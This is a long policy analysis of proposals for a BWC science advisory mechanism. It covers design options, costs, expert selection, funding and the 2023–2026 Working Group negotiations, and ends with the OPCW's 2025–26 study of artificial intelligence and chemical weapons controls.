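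An open body would let every state party send an expert or two. It could draw on far more specialists, officials from many countries would learn about the science and the treaty together, and countries would not have to compete for seats. But governments could send whomever they liked, including diplomats, so the discussion might soon stop being technical. The science academies examined this problem at a roundtable in April 2016. One group of participants concluded that agreeing on a consensus report in an open meeting would take too much time from the substance, according to IAP's summary of the roundtable, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. The 2019 science meeting, which had 96 national delegations and produced one-sentence summaries, supports their conclusion. Supporters of an open body could answer that this was not the separate meeting of experts they wanted.

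A hybrid would combine an open meeting of experts with a small committee. In the version Revill and colleagues outline, experts from any state party meet for a week, and a member of the Implementation Support Unit writes up the technical discussion. A committee of 20 then turns the write-up into short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations. The OPCW offers a partial precedent, since its Scientific Advisory Board drew heavily on workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry when preparing advice for the first two CWC review conferences.

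In the hybrid model, every government can contribute through a large body, and a small committee writes the reports. This makes it the easiest model to accept, but it is also slower because one body waits for the other. If the large body can change what the committee writes, the committee loses its independence and becomes little more than a drafting group for governments. The draft now under negotiation follows this model, with an open Review Group and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 members.

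Revill and colleagues estimated the annual cost of each model in US dollars:

| Item | Small committee | Open body | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and expenses | 166,150 | 82,400 | 155,408 |
| Meeting rooms | 6,160 | 3,850 | 6,160 |
| Translation of reports | 44,200 | 44,200 | 49,725 |
| One full-time staff post | 188,580 | 188,580 | 188,580 |
| Total | 405,090 | 319,030 | 399,873 |

The staff post is the largest item in every column and costs more than twice the difference between the cheapest and most expensive models. A committee that did its drafting online would save $75,460 and cost about as much as the open body. The estimate understates the full cost of the open body because it covers travel for only 20 experts from poorer countries, while most governments would pay for their own experts.

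None of these figures includes interpretation, which could change the comparison. Participants in the academies' roundtable heard that a staff member costs about as much as four days of meetings with simultaneous interpretation. At that ratio, a five-day interpreted meeting would cost roughly $236,000, more than half the estimated total for any of the models. A committee of 25 could probably work in one language more easily than a meeting open to 189 states. Even so, Revill and colleagues expected many states parties to pay less than $100 a year, so cost is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

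### Who appoints the experts

Russia wanted the three regional groups to appoint the members, each acting by consensus within the group. The committee could begin work only when all three had finished, so a single government could have kept it from meeting by holding up its own group's appointments. Germany and its partners proposed seven members from each group, although the groups differ greatly in size. Russia noted that the 20 seats on the committee that steers BWC conferences are normally divided into ten for the non-aligned, six for the Western Group and four for the Eastern Europeans.

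At the OPCW, governments nominate experts and one official chooses among them. The nearest equivalent for the BWC would be to let the chair of the annual meeting choose, with help from the Implementation Support Unit, as in Revill and colleagues' hybrid model. The BWC could also use an open call. Some World Health Organization (WHO) bodies let experts put themselves forward, which widens the field and makes selection more transparent. But governments seem reluctant to give up control over selection. Just under half of those surveyed wanted a secretariat to select participants, and one respondent wrote "technical screening – yes, selection – no".

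The best available arrangement seems to be for governments to nominate candidates and one person to choose among them. Governments still decide who is eligible, but none can keep a seat empty. If states parties insist on approving the list, they should at least approve it as a whole rather than vote on each name. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) records that delegates were becoming more favourable to such an arrangement by February 2026.

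### Personal capacity or national representation

Most proposals for a committee call for independent experts. Russia's did too, though it allowed members from defence and military organisations, who often know the most about the subject. But formal independence has limits. Revill and colleagues cite Katie Smallwood's finding that some members of the OPCW's board had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations.

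Of the 39 governments that answered UNIDIR's question about protecting independence, 31 supported explicit instructions to keep to technical matters. Twenty-six supported having each expert declare that they act in a personal capacity, and 24 supported a declaration of competing interests. These measures are easy to adopt and worth having, but a government can still instruct an expert privately. The rule for replacing an expert who leaves is a better test of independence, because a government that names the successor in effect controls the seat.

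There is still a serious argument for national representatives. The BWC relies on national laws and agencies, so advice does little unless it reaches them. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) concedes that international advisory bodies often have little access to national decision-makers and depend on delegations to take the advice home. The paper comes from the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific unions and academies, which formed an expert group to advise the Working Group. An official who helped write a report would have more reason to take it to their government than a delegate who only received it.

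A hybrid can largely meet this concern by letting officials take part in the open body while independent experts write the report. Forman and colleagues also argue that delegations pay more attention to a body they find credible, and they consider independence essential to credibility. They rely on experience and argument rather than new data, but the OPCW's record gives their view some support.

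### Who sets the questions

A scientific body can answer only the questions it is asked, and some of those are not scientific. Revill and colleagues quote a complaint that governments had used the OPCW's board as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only looked technical. The dispute over whether brewing counts as synthesis fits that description.

Review conferences could set the questions every five years, but the academies' roundtable found little support for this and wanted more flexibility. Britain and the United States suggested that the annual meeting set them instead. That would be quicker in theory, but The Trench points out that states parties have refused to let any meeting except a review conference take substantive decisions. One of UNIDIR's respondents warned that the choice of topics "must not be subject to 'veto'".

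The survey suggests a way round this. Of the governments that answered, 33 of 37 thought states parties should have an important or essential part in setting priorities, and 33 of 39 thought the same of the experts. Both groups could have a part if a review conference approved a broad standing mandate, governments sent in questions, and the experts added subjects of their own. Russia's terms of reference came close to this, because they covered any scientific development relevant to the treaty. But they let states parties decide whether to set up temporary working groups, where most of the detailed work would happen.

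Experts should also be able to send back a bad question. The European Union's scientific advisers first write a scoping paper to check whether scientists can reasonably answer officials' question.

### Facts, recommendations and dissent

Governments want recommendations, at least in principle. Of the 38 that answered a question about possible written outputs, 37 rated recommendations important or essential. However, some participants at the academies' roundtable felt strongly that a scientific body should stay out of policy. Scientists may know little about the politics of the treaty, and governments weigh costs and law as well as technical advice.

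It is better to limit the kind of recommendation experts can make than to restrict their reports to facts. A purely factual report would leave states parties to work out the implications themselves, as the old meetings did, and it would still not be neutral, since somebody has to choose which facts to include. Experts could advise states parties to clarify whether a modified bioregulator counts as a toxin, and explain the chemistry that makes the question hard. Governments would decide whether to agree on a new understanding and how to word it.

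The form of the advice also matters. At UNIDIR's two dialogues in Geneva on 20 and 21 August 2026, speakers with experience of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board stressed that scientific advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats. UNIDIR reports that they recommended short written briefs and informal briefings. These would suit an ambassador, but a national specialist would still need the underlying technical report. Of the 41 governments that answered in 2021, 30 called such specialists an essential audience.

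In the survey, 24 of 40 governments favoured including minority views when the experts disagreed, and 16 supported voting procedures. Russia also provided for minority views on conclusions and recommendations, but its rules required the experts to adopt every report by consensus. One member could therefore have held up a report that already recorded his dissent.

One group at the academies' roundtable considered letting the chair report alone, which is quicker but carries less weight, as the fate of the 2019 chair's annex shows. Experts can also answer questionnaires in several rounds, with an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons after each. The Secretary-General's board used this method to narrow its disagreements before writing.

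It would be better still to let a large majority adopt the report and let dissenters explain their reasons in the text. A government could abuse this by telling an expert to dissent so that it can quote the dissent later. That is a much smaller problem than having no report, and other scientists can judge the dissenter's reasons.

### Geographical and gender balance

Forman and colleagues want the experts to be geographically diverse and gender-balanced, with the flexibility to bring in other specialists, partly because expertise is so unevenly spread. They cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight measures for dual-use research of concern, meaning research that could easily be used to cause harm. They also found that only twelve states parties, plus the non-aligned group, submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences.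 A body that relied on submitted papers would hear mostly from the same few governments.

Reserving seats by region can leave out the best specialist, and experience at the WHO suggests that this does happen in fields with very few experts. But states parties want both expertise and regional balance. In UNIDIR's survey, 39 of 41 rated technical expertise important or essential as a criterion, and 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation. A committee of about 20 has enough seats for a selector to look for both, whereas a group of seven, like the European Union's chief advisers, would be too small for a treaty with members on every continent. Temporary groups can fill the remaining gaps in expertise.

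Agreeing on a gender criterion may be harder now than in 2021. At the February 2026 session, many delegations pressed for language on equitable geographical and gender representation, and the United States wanted to remove all of it, according to CBW Events. Without that language, a selector could still seek a balanced group, but governments would have less reason to nominate one.

### Regular or voluntary funding

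States parties can pay for a mechanism through assessed contributions, which all of them owe, or through voluntary contributions from donors. Half of the 40 governments that answered preferred a combination, and ten preferred voluntary money alone. Non-aligned respondents were more inclined than others to rely on voluntary money. This preference is understandable for governments with tight budgets, but relying on donors would raise the same doubts about their influence as the OPCW's trust fund does.

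Voluntary funding also makes it hard to plan. One interviewee, speaking of a scientific panel at the UN Environment Programme, said that uncertainty about money had made it very difficult even to bring people together. Russia's plan would have funded one session a year as part of the regular costs of the treaty's work programme and everything else through a trust fund, much as the OPCW does.

The governments' answers were least consistent on travel. Of 40 governments, 17 were willing to cover it for experts from low- and middle-income countries, and 14 for all participants. Even if no government chose both options, only 31 were willing to fund any travel, fewer than the 37 that wanted geographical balance. A mechanism that does not pay for travel will get its experts mainly from countries that can afford to send them. At a minimum, the regular budget should cover the staff post and travel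 for members who need it, with donors paying for additional studies.

### Objections to having a mechanism at all

One objection to any permanent body is that it would politicise science, because governments would pick friendly experts and then cite them as authorities. Smallwood's findings show that the risk is real. But governments already argue about science at BWC meetings, where their diplomats do most of the talking, so a permanent body should be compared with those meetings. Independent appointment, published reports and recorded dissent would make political pressure easier to see, and a good chair can help by keeping the discussion on evidence.

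Some participants in the academies' roundtable raised a subtler version of this objection, noting that governments can use long technical discussions to put off political decisions, as happened with synthesis at the OPCW. A science mechanism cannot prevent that by itself, but states parties could reduce the risk by setting deadlines for the experts' report and for their own reply.

A BWC science body need not duplicate the work of the WHO, which already follows outbreaks and advises countries on laboratory safety. Forman and colleagues point out that a natural epidemic or an accident in a peaceful laboratory is not a biological attack, and that responding to it falls outside the BWC. The new body would advise on what a discovery means for Article I, which is not the WHO's task.

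The objection is stronger where the work overlaps. Russia's terms of reference included disease surveillance and national management of biological risks, and the WHO already offers countries a tool for finding gaps in how they manage those risks. A BWC body should use that work rather than repeat it. Participants at the academies' roundtable broadly agreed on involving the WHO and the international organisations for food and animal health. Russia's rules, though, would have required observers to get written permission to attend.

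A scientific review could also spread hazardous information. Even if the papers it draws on are public, a ranked list of the most worrying developments would save a hostile reader a lot of work. Governments rarely need that much detail to decide what to oversee. Several participants at the roundtable preferred that the body look for trends rather than examine particular advances, which would also be safer. One of UNIDIR's respondents suggested closed sessions for sensitive subjects. Closed sessions are more plausible with 25 people than with experts from every member state, so the risk of spreading hazardous information is a stronger objection to a fully open body than to a committee. However, governments outside the room would have to trust a conclusion without seeing all the reasons for it.

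The suspicion that a science mechanism would be disguised verification has some basis. Nearly all the governments in UNIDIR's survey wanted it to consider how science affects compliance, and Forman and colleagues expect that states might ask it about the technical side of verification. But studying how an inspector could tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant is different from inspecting a plant. States parties could write this distinction into the mandate by letting the experts assess technologies and methods but not any country's conduct. The speakers at UNIDIR's August dialogue agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory.

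That answer may reassure a government that fears verification, but it will not satisfy one that wants it. In a 2015 paper that The Trench quotes, Iran argued that monitoring science was a job for an authorised body, and that states could consider creating one in a "multilaterally negotiated and legally binding instrument". On that view, an advisory committee alone is too weak to be worth having. The Trench also notes that a government which thinks a science mechanism unimportant can still use its consent as a bargaining chip. Better rules on membership or dissent would not persuade such a government, because it wants something outside the mechanism in return.

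## The draft BWC mechanism and the negotiations of 2023 to 2026

The 2022 review conference dealt with the science mechanism in two sentences (paragraph 19 of its decisions), which stated the mechanism's purpose and left its design to the BWC Working Group. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), drafters gradually removed detail from earlier versions during the conference's final week as they looked for wording that everyone could accept.

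The Working Group therefore had to design the mechanism almost from scratch. It had to divide 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026 among seven broad topics, including verification, and a parallel decision on a cooperation mechanism. By the end of August 2026 it had five days left. Delegates had provisionally accepted most of a design, but none of it bound any government.

### The design on paper

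Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who has chaired the BWC Working Group since August 2024, set out a complete design for the mechanism in a draft report dated 1 October 2025. The group issued the report before its December session. The mechanism would be purely advisory, "not intended to possess decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy", but its experts could make recommendations about dangerous and useful developments, the governance of science, and education.

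A cycle of work would go like this:

1. The review conference chooses broad themes by consensus. Within those themes, the annual meeting of states parties can assign specific topics, and the experts or individual governments can propose others.
2. The Review Group, to which every state party may nominate one expert, meets for four days a year and writes a broad review of the topics.
3. The Reporting Committee takes that review into account and holds two meetings of three days each. It writes an annual report with findings and recommendations.
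4. Both documents go to the next annual meeting, along with a factual summary from the mechanism's chair.
5. Before each review conference, the mechanism also prepares a broad study of what new science means for the treaty.

Each year, states parties would appoint a chair and two vice-chairs, together called the bureau, to preside over both bodies. If a narrow technical question needed closer study, the committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside specialists.

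The experts would serve as individuals, generally for three years with one possible renewal. They would meet in closed session and have to disclose conflicts of interest. The draft gave the committee "up to 25" members in one place and exactly 25 in another, and it left the length of their term blank.

The mechanism's funding would be more secure than that of the OPCW's board, which relies on donors for much of its work. Assessed contributions would pay for the Review Group's meeting, both committee meetings, the committee members' participation and three new full-time posts in the Implementation Support Unit. But the draft does not guarantee travel money for the Review Group's experts, so those from poorer countries might have to take part online.

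The draft also repeats the OPCW's main omission by not requiring states parties to reply to the advice they would receive every year. It does not guarantee publication either, since the Implementation Support Unit "may" post the findings online.

A single objector could stop the work at many points. States parties would choose the themes, the committee and the bureau by consensus, and the experts would also adopt their reports by consensus. Creating a temporary working group and then approving its members would each require a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline. The mechanism would then need renewal at the next review conference.

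Consensus among the experts might be the least troublesome of these requirements, because their reports are to include "different and any minority views". At the February 2026 session, many delegations that wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could present differing opinions side by side, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An expert who disagreed would then have little reason to block the text, although the rule would still allow it.

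### What delegates changed in 2026

Delegates revised the design in February and August 2026. The main changes and open points were:

| Part of the design | Draft of October 2025 | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Reporting Committee | "Up to 25" in one place, 25 in another | Up to 25 |
| Review Group's annual review | Goes to the committee, which presents it with its own report | Review Group reports to states parties every year; the review conference gets a five-year compilation |
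| Vacancies on the committee | The review conference's president appoints a replacement after consultations | States parties meet informally to decide on a replacement |
| Appointment of the bureau | By the annual meeting, or the review conference in its year | Mostly agreed, with two phrases open, one of them about consensus |
| Geographical and gender balance | Included | Still disputed |

The reporting schedule was a compromise between delegations that wanted timely annual reports and those that wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider reports. It provides for both, but according to CBW Events, the compromise also added the words "through the Review Group". If the committee's advice can reach governments only through this larger group, the committee's independence will depend on whether the group may change the advice. A government that disliked a finding would have an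 expert in the Review Group but might not have one on the committee.

The new rule on vacancies stops the government that nominated a departing expert from naming the successor on its own. But if all the states parties have to agree on a replacement, any one of them can keep the seat empty. The October draft avoided this problem by letting one person choose the replacement.

In February, delegates also disagreed about how long the mechanism should last. One option was for each review conference to renew it, and the other was for it to continue until a review conference ended it. Because these decisions require consensus, a single government could close the mechanism after five years under the first option by refusing to renew it. Under the second, a single supporter could keep it open by refusing to end it.

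Delegations moved further from agreement on representation in August. Niger proposed that the committee's membership should reflect equitable geographical representation, not merely give it "due reflection". Many delegations supported at least part of this, and only the United States declined to join a consensus. Pakistan, which led the informal talks on science, then proposed a compromise text. In the automatic transcript of the final meeting published by the United Nations, Spain objected that "gender balance" had already been a concession and that it would not dilute the term further. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities, so a committee without members from some regions would have blind spots. Uganda's delegate said that his country has frequent outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without such representation.

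Panama and Uganda were making a point about expertise as well as fairness. Someone who has managed an outbreak in Uganda knows things about detecting an unusual disease there that a molecular biologist in Boston probably doesn't, and a committee of 25 can include both.

### The evening of 12 December 2024

The Working Group came closest to setting up the mechanism in late 2024, before it had written most of this text. Meyer proposed taking the science and cooperation mechanisms out of the wider negotiation so that a special conference could adopt both in 2025. On 12 December, the day before the session ended, delegates were working on the wording in private and expected to continue late into the night. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that Russia then took a position that stopped the talks.

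The argument was about paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions. Under that paragraph, the Working Group adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work" and sends it to the 2027 review conference, or to an earlier special conference if states parties request one. In Russia's reading, this also applied to the two mechanisms, so no conference could adopt them until the group had finished all seven of its other topics.

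Meyer was furious. In a speech the next morning, he complained that delegates now had "to finish every item on the agenda before these mechanisms can breathe life" and said the mechanisms would at best be "born old" (reprinted in BioWeapons Prevention Project, *Fifth Session closure*, 2024). Nearly 40 delegations spoke afterwards, and many expressed regret. The session closed without adopting even the routine report that records who attended.

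Russia's reading has some support in the text. Paragraph 16 describes a single report, where the group's recommendations would naturally go. But the decisions on the two mechanisms are in separate sections of the document, and neither makes its mechanism conditional on agreement about verification or anything else. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the conference that adopted the wording, rejected Russia's interpretation. So did 39 governments in a joint paper, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union. No African or Latin American government sponsored the paper.

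Even if the majority had the better legal argument, it would not have helped them much, because Russia could still withhold consensus. Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the depositaries would convene a special conference if a majority of states parties asked for one, and France had a declaration ready for them to sign. But that conference would also have been expected to decide by consensus. Meyer's draft of October 2025 put the mechanisms and the seven topics into one report, so in practice Russia got the sequence it wanted.

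In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) welcomed the Working Group and listed a scientific advisory committee among Russia's own proposals for strengthening the treaty. It also wanted a mechanism for investigating alleged breaches under Article VI, and mobile biomedical units to help after a biological attack or during an epidemic. Russia had been proposing such a committee since 2016, which suggests that its objection in 2024 was about the order and packaging of the measures, not about whether experts should advise the treaty's members.

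Iran took a similar position on the package for different reasons. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2024), it told the same session that the group had to carry out its mandate fully and in a balanced way, and that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." In August 2025 Iran asked for equal treatment of every element of the mandate. Guthrie sees Iran's position as based on substance, whereas Russia seemed to him to be using procedure to prevent a discussion of substance. He concedes that outsiders have no clear evidence of what either government wants from the BWC.

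### A slow reading in December 2025

A year later, in December 2025, the group failed because it ran out of time, not because of any single objection. It had five days to go through a 29-page draft report. By Thursday night, after two evening sessions, it had reached page 15, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). When Meyer closed the session on Friday, the group was starting page 21 and had agreed on about half of the text.

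Delegates spent all of Friday's negotiating time on the cooperation mechanism, mainly on the composition of the small group that would steer it. The science mechanism came in the next annex, which the plenary had apparently not reached. BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) attributes some of the delay to Iran, which repeatedly proposed amendments based on positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. Because decisions required consensus, the chair could not settle these amendments by majority vote, and delegates had to discuss each one again.

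The group added a five-day session in February 2026 by cutting the August session from two weeks to one.

### Why a science body depends on trade and aid

The cooperation mechanism has little technical connection with the science mechanism, but governments treat the two as a pair. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. They are paired because of the treaty's basic bargain. States gave up biological weapons and accepted controls on hostile uses of biology, in return for a promise in Article X that this would not hold back peaceful uses. Many developing countries therefore want practical help at the same time as any new security measure. A decision to develop the cooperation mechanism was also a key part of the 2022 consensus.

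The proposed structure resembles the science mechanism's, with an Advisory Group open to all states parties, a small Steering Group and a fund for projects. Three disputes have delayed it, and each could also delay the science mechanism.

**Sanctions and export controls.** Some importing countries want the right to challenge refusals to export equipment or materials to them. They regard economic sanctions, and refusals to export goods for peaceful use, as contrary to Article X. Exporting countries want to keep the right to judge for themselves whether a shipment could contribute to a weapon. Both positions are reasonable, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and the exporter has to decide before anyone knows how it will be used.

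India and Norway led the talks on sanctions in August. India urged delegations to distinguish what was essential to them from what was desirable, and offered text drawn largely from earlier review conferences and the CWC. A facilitator described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said.

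The remaining disagreements were over single words. India presented a compromise that it had worked out with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. Cuba then asked to replace "challenges" to cooperation with "obstacles", which suggests that somebody put them there. The United States wanted the text to say that the Advisory Group "may" report on cooperation, because of the possible implications of a stronger word, while Iran wanted "will". Both governments may have cared about the verb because an annual report that had to cover cooperation could become a regular record of complaints about export refusals.

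India reminded delegates that the fund had started out with assessed contributions, and that supporters had accepted voluntary ones instead to seek consensus. The European Union is an obvious donor but is not a state party. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The United States objected to text allowing money from outside the states parties, while everyone else who spoke in that plenary favoured a wider pool of donors. CBW Events describes the American reasons as unclear and suggests they might reflect a change in national policy.

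At the February session, delegates discussed giving observer rights in the Steering Group to states parties that contributed more than 10 percent of the fund's annual target, and to other donors that contributed more than 20 percent. Critics said this would give funders too much influence. Supporters answered that donors might otherwise lack confidence and give less. Russia objected because it opposes letting observers address BWC meetings at all. In August, India suggested that donors from outside the treaty could join the larger Advisory Group instead, which would keep the Steering Group small. That seems a fair compromise, but Canada and South Africa, which led the talks on the fund, reported no consensus by the end of the session.

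The package also includes a new working group on verification. Delegates broadly agree on creating the group but not on what it should discuss. In February the United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to verify compliance with Article X too. India asked in August that any verification arrangement apply to all states parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Delegates settled most of the remaining points on scope by the end of the August session, using wording from Article I.

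### Consensus and the annual meeting

On the first day of the August session, Meyer postponed discussion of the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting of states parties so that work on other subjects could continue. The next day he also postponed discussion of sanctions. The delay may have been good tactics, but the first two subjects affect nearly every part of the science mechanism.

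Supporters of a strict consensus rule say that multilateral cooperation rests on it. A government that expects to be outnumbered has an obvious reason to favour the rule. Opponents say it has become a veto. In August 2025, the few delegations that pressed hardest for consensus included some that had recently blocked it. Guthrie sees an irony in the protocol talks of 2001, which the need for consensus halted after the United States said it could not accept any result, although a number of delegations wanted to continue. He wonders how many of the diplomats who now insist on consensus know what their predecessors said about it then.

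The dispute over the annual meeting is about whether it can make substantive decisions or must leave them all to the review conference. Under the October 2025 draft, the annual meeting would appoint the bureau, assign topics, deal with the budget and receive the reports. If only the review conference could do these things, even a simple decision might have to wait five years.

Yet the annual meeting is an unreliable basis for the mechanism. The meetings of 2023 and 2024 did little more than set the next year's dates, because Russia's objections about the participation of observers prevented them from adopting rules of procedure. The 2025 meeting did not use all its time, and delegates spent the rest on the Working Group's text. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) also shows that the 2022 conference authorised annual meetings only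 from 2023 to 2026. Everyone seems to want them to continue, but the 2027 conference will have to decide that as well. A government that blocked the annual meeting for reasons unrelated to science could leave the mechanism without a new chair or new topics. The draft would limit the damage a little by keeping the old bureau in office until states parties appoint another.

There is a precedent for giving the annual meeting more power, since the 2017 meeting adopted the work programme that the 2016 review conference had failed to agree. If the 2027 conference fails to appoint the Reporting Committee, letting the next annual meeting appoint it could save several years.

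### What 93.5 percent measures

The Implementation Support Unit tracks how much of the draft report delegates have accepted. It marks text green once they accept it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have done so only in informal talks. Green and yellow text together made up about 60 percent of the draft at the start of the February 2026 session and 75 percent at its close. By 21 August the share had reached 93.5 percent.

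That is rapid progress after three slow years, but the figure is weaker evidence that states will reach agreement than it seems. Delegates accept green text *ad referendum*, which here means on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they don't, no government has to stand by any paragraph it accepted. A report that is 93.5 percent agreed therefore does not legally bind states parties to anything.

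The count also gives every word the same weight. Delegates could accept everything around the two words "by consensus" and still disagree about whether one government may stop the mechanism's work. Meyer deliberately left the hardest subjects until last, and in February he said that much of what remained needed political choices rather than clarification.

Delegations have already reopened some of the yellow text. On 17 August Meyer expected to turn it green quickly, as in earlier sessions, but delegations objected to a number of paragraphs, starting with the first, that they had accepted in informal consultations. He asked them why they had sent delegates to those consultations.

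On the last afternoon, the unresolved question of consensus undid work on the science mechanism. Pakistan had proposed a new version of a paragraph on the mechanism and thought delegates were very close to agreement. Russia asked for square brackets, which mark disputed text, around the whole paragraph because it saw the content as tied to the principle of consensus. Germany then asked for brackets around "by consensus". Russia responded by asking to keep the chair's older version, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw its text from the draft, although nobody had attacked the compromise on its merits.

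Some of the delays had practical causes. Five small groups worked in parallel for part of the week, and several delegations had only one person available. On the final afternoon, Australia said it was seeing one text for the first time, then accepted it within the hour, so a government that asks for more time is not always stalling.

The number does reflect broad support. Most delegates Guthrie has spoken to favour the overall package, though each could name parts they would have left out. He also points out that diplomats make their final concessions only when time is very short. Both Russia and the United States would have to make some. In August the United States stood alone on representation and outside donors, so Russia and Iran were not the only holdouts.

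### Why failure could mean 2032

The latest draft, the seventh revision of the text that Meyer brought to the August session, went to delegations on 27 August 2026. The facilitators planned to continue informal talks during the autumn. The tenth session, the last scheduled, is due on 7–11 December. UNODA lists two three-hour meetings a day, or 30 hours in all. The annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

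The December session will take place in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva site. In August the group met in the main building, where small rooms one floor below made the parallel talks work better than they would have in the Tempus Building. The change of venue is a minor handicap, but it matters more because the session has only 30 hours.

If the group adopts its report, the 2027 conference can establish the mechanism, but a badly drafted decision could still delay its work. Under an idea that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would collect nominations and consult governments before a review conference, which would then approve the committee as a package. But the mechanism won't exist before the 2027 conference, so it will have no chair to do this. Taken literally, such a rule could leave the first committee waiting until the next review conference,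 in 2032. Meyer warned delegates in August that they might have to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. A one-off rule for the first appointments is the obvious answer. His October 2025 draft already included part of such a rule, under which the conference's president would help set up the mechanism.

If the group does not adopt a report, its mandate ends and no other body has the task of finishing the text. The 2027 conference could try to finish it, but would have only a few weeks to do so while also reviewing the treaty article by article. Or it could start another negotiation, which would probably report to the 2032 conference. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks that might produce nothing.

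Bencini, who left Geneva after the August session, told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and they would be back where they were in 2021. A later group could still take up the draft text, but the people who negotiated it might be harder to replace. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of those in the room had taken part in the preparatory work on scientific advice organised for diplomats before the 2022 conference.

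Governments that want a mechanism sooner have other options, but none is attractive. A majority could request a special conference, but it would face the same objections. The rules of procedure allow voting, but BWC members have never voted, and most hesitate to start because they might be in the minority next time. Some individual delegates have begun to talk about moving the work to another forum, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. But it bans only the use of biological weapons. Experts working under it could help investigate an attack, but governments would still have to consider under the BWC what a new technique means for the ban on developing weapons.

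## What the two treaties found when they examined AI

The BWC's science mechanism exists only as a draft, so it has no results to judge yet. But in February 2024, a network of science academies brought experts to Trieste, Italy, to rehearse something like it on the subject of AI, acting for two days as the missing advisory body. Under the CWC, a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board spent 2025 on a full study of AI and reported in March 2026.

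One exercise was an official study and the other a simulation, but both had to work out what AI systems could do while those systems kept changing.

### How the OPCW came to study AI

The Scientific Advisory Board noticed AI early but moved slowly. Its 2018 report to the CWC's review conference had a section on big data and AI and recommended further assessment. The board followed up with a two-day workshop in June 2022. According to the OPCW, the board advised it in February 2023 to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider the opportunities as well as the risks.

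The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. The Director-General met ten AI experts in April, the board recommended a working group in May, and he announced one to the Executive Council in July. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on using AI to implement the treaty. It drew 190 people from governments, industry, universities and other organisations, representing 46 of the 193 states parties. The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge, which the working group later called a first step towards finding out how accurate and useful computer-generated chemical data are.

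The Director-General could set up the group without a vote. Even so, the group's report came about 22 months after the board's recommendation and just over three years after the board's 2023 advice.

### Fifteen members and one year

The Director-General asked the group to describe the state of the art, and the progress it expected soon, in six technical areas. He also asked what might reveal misuse of AI, which tools the OPCW could already use, how AI might affect verification, and which existing rules for AI could help prevent misuse. The members divided the technical areas among four subgroups:

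- planning and automating chemical synthesis;
- the curation, protection and reliability of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals, and combining data from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

The group had 15 members, three from the board and 12 from universities, industry and the armed forces, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. (Hotchkiss is the board's secretary, and Mousannif was the group's vice-chair.) The members represented 14 states parties. They met in The Hague in April and September 2025 and in Shanghai in June, with online meetings in between, and heard 26 presentations, ten of them by members of the group. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so support came from a wider range of governments than the OPCW's usual donors.

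The group also used AI. In an annex, members wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, had helped them combine different people's contributions into draft text over several months, and that human experts made the final decisions. The annex does not identify which passages began as a model's draft.

All the members had to agree on the findings and recommendations, and a consensus text can leave out real disagreements. OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025) records one from the April meeting. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist in the group, argued that truly predictive models of chemistry were still decades away, while the subgroup on synthesis agreed that software already planned chemical syntheses reliably and that this was largely a solved problem. Both views may be partly right, because a plan that looks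 sound can fail in the laboratory. An outside speaker estimated that 30 to 50 percent of chemical reactions fail. But the two views suggest quite different levels of concern about what a person without training could do with the software.

### Definitions and schedules

None of the group's 16 recommendations would change the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon, and the Director-General had not directly asked about the definition. This is unsurprising, since the general purpose criterion already covers new chemicals.

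The schedules are more exposed. The group concluded that many chemicals related to known warfare agents fall outside present controls and might be similarly lethal. People could misuse AI to find these chemicals, but the OPCW could use it to find them first. The group recommended that the OPCW's staff explore AI tools for mapping these chemicals and identifying ways of making them that the schedules would miss. It said this work could suggest future changes to the schedules.

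This would reverse the order of events with the Novichok agents, which states parties listed only after someone had used one. It could also help answer Russia's 2019 objection about chemicals that nobody had made, since a model can at least estimate their toxicity.

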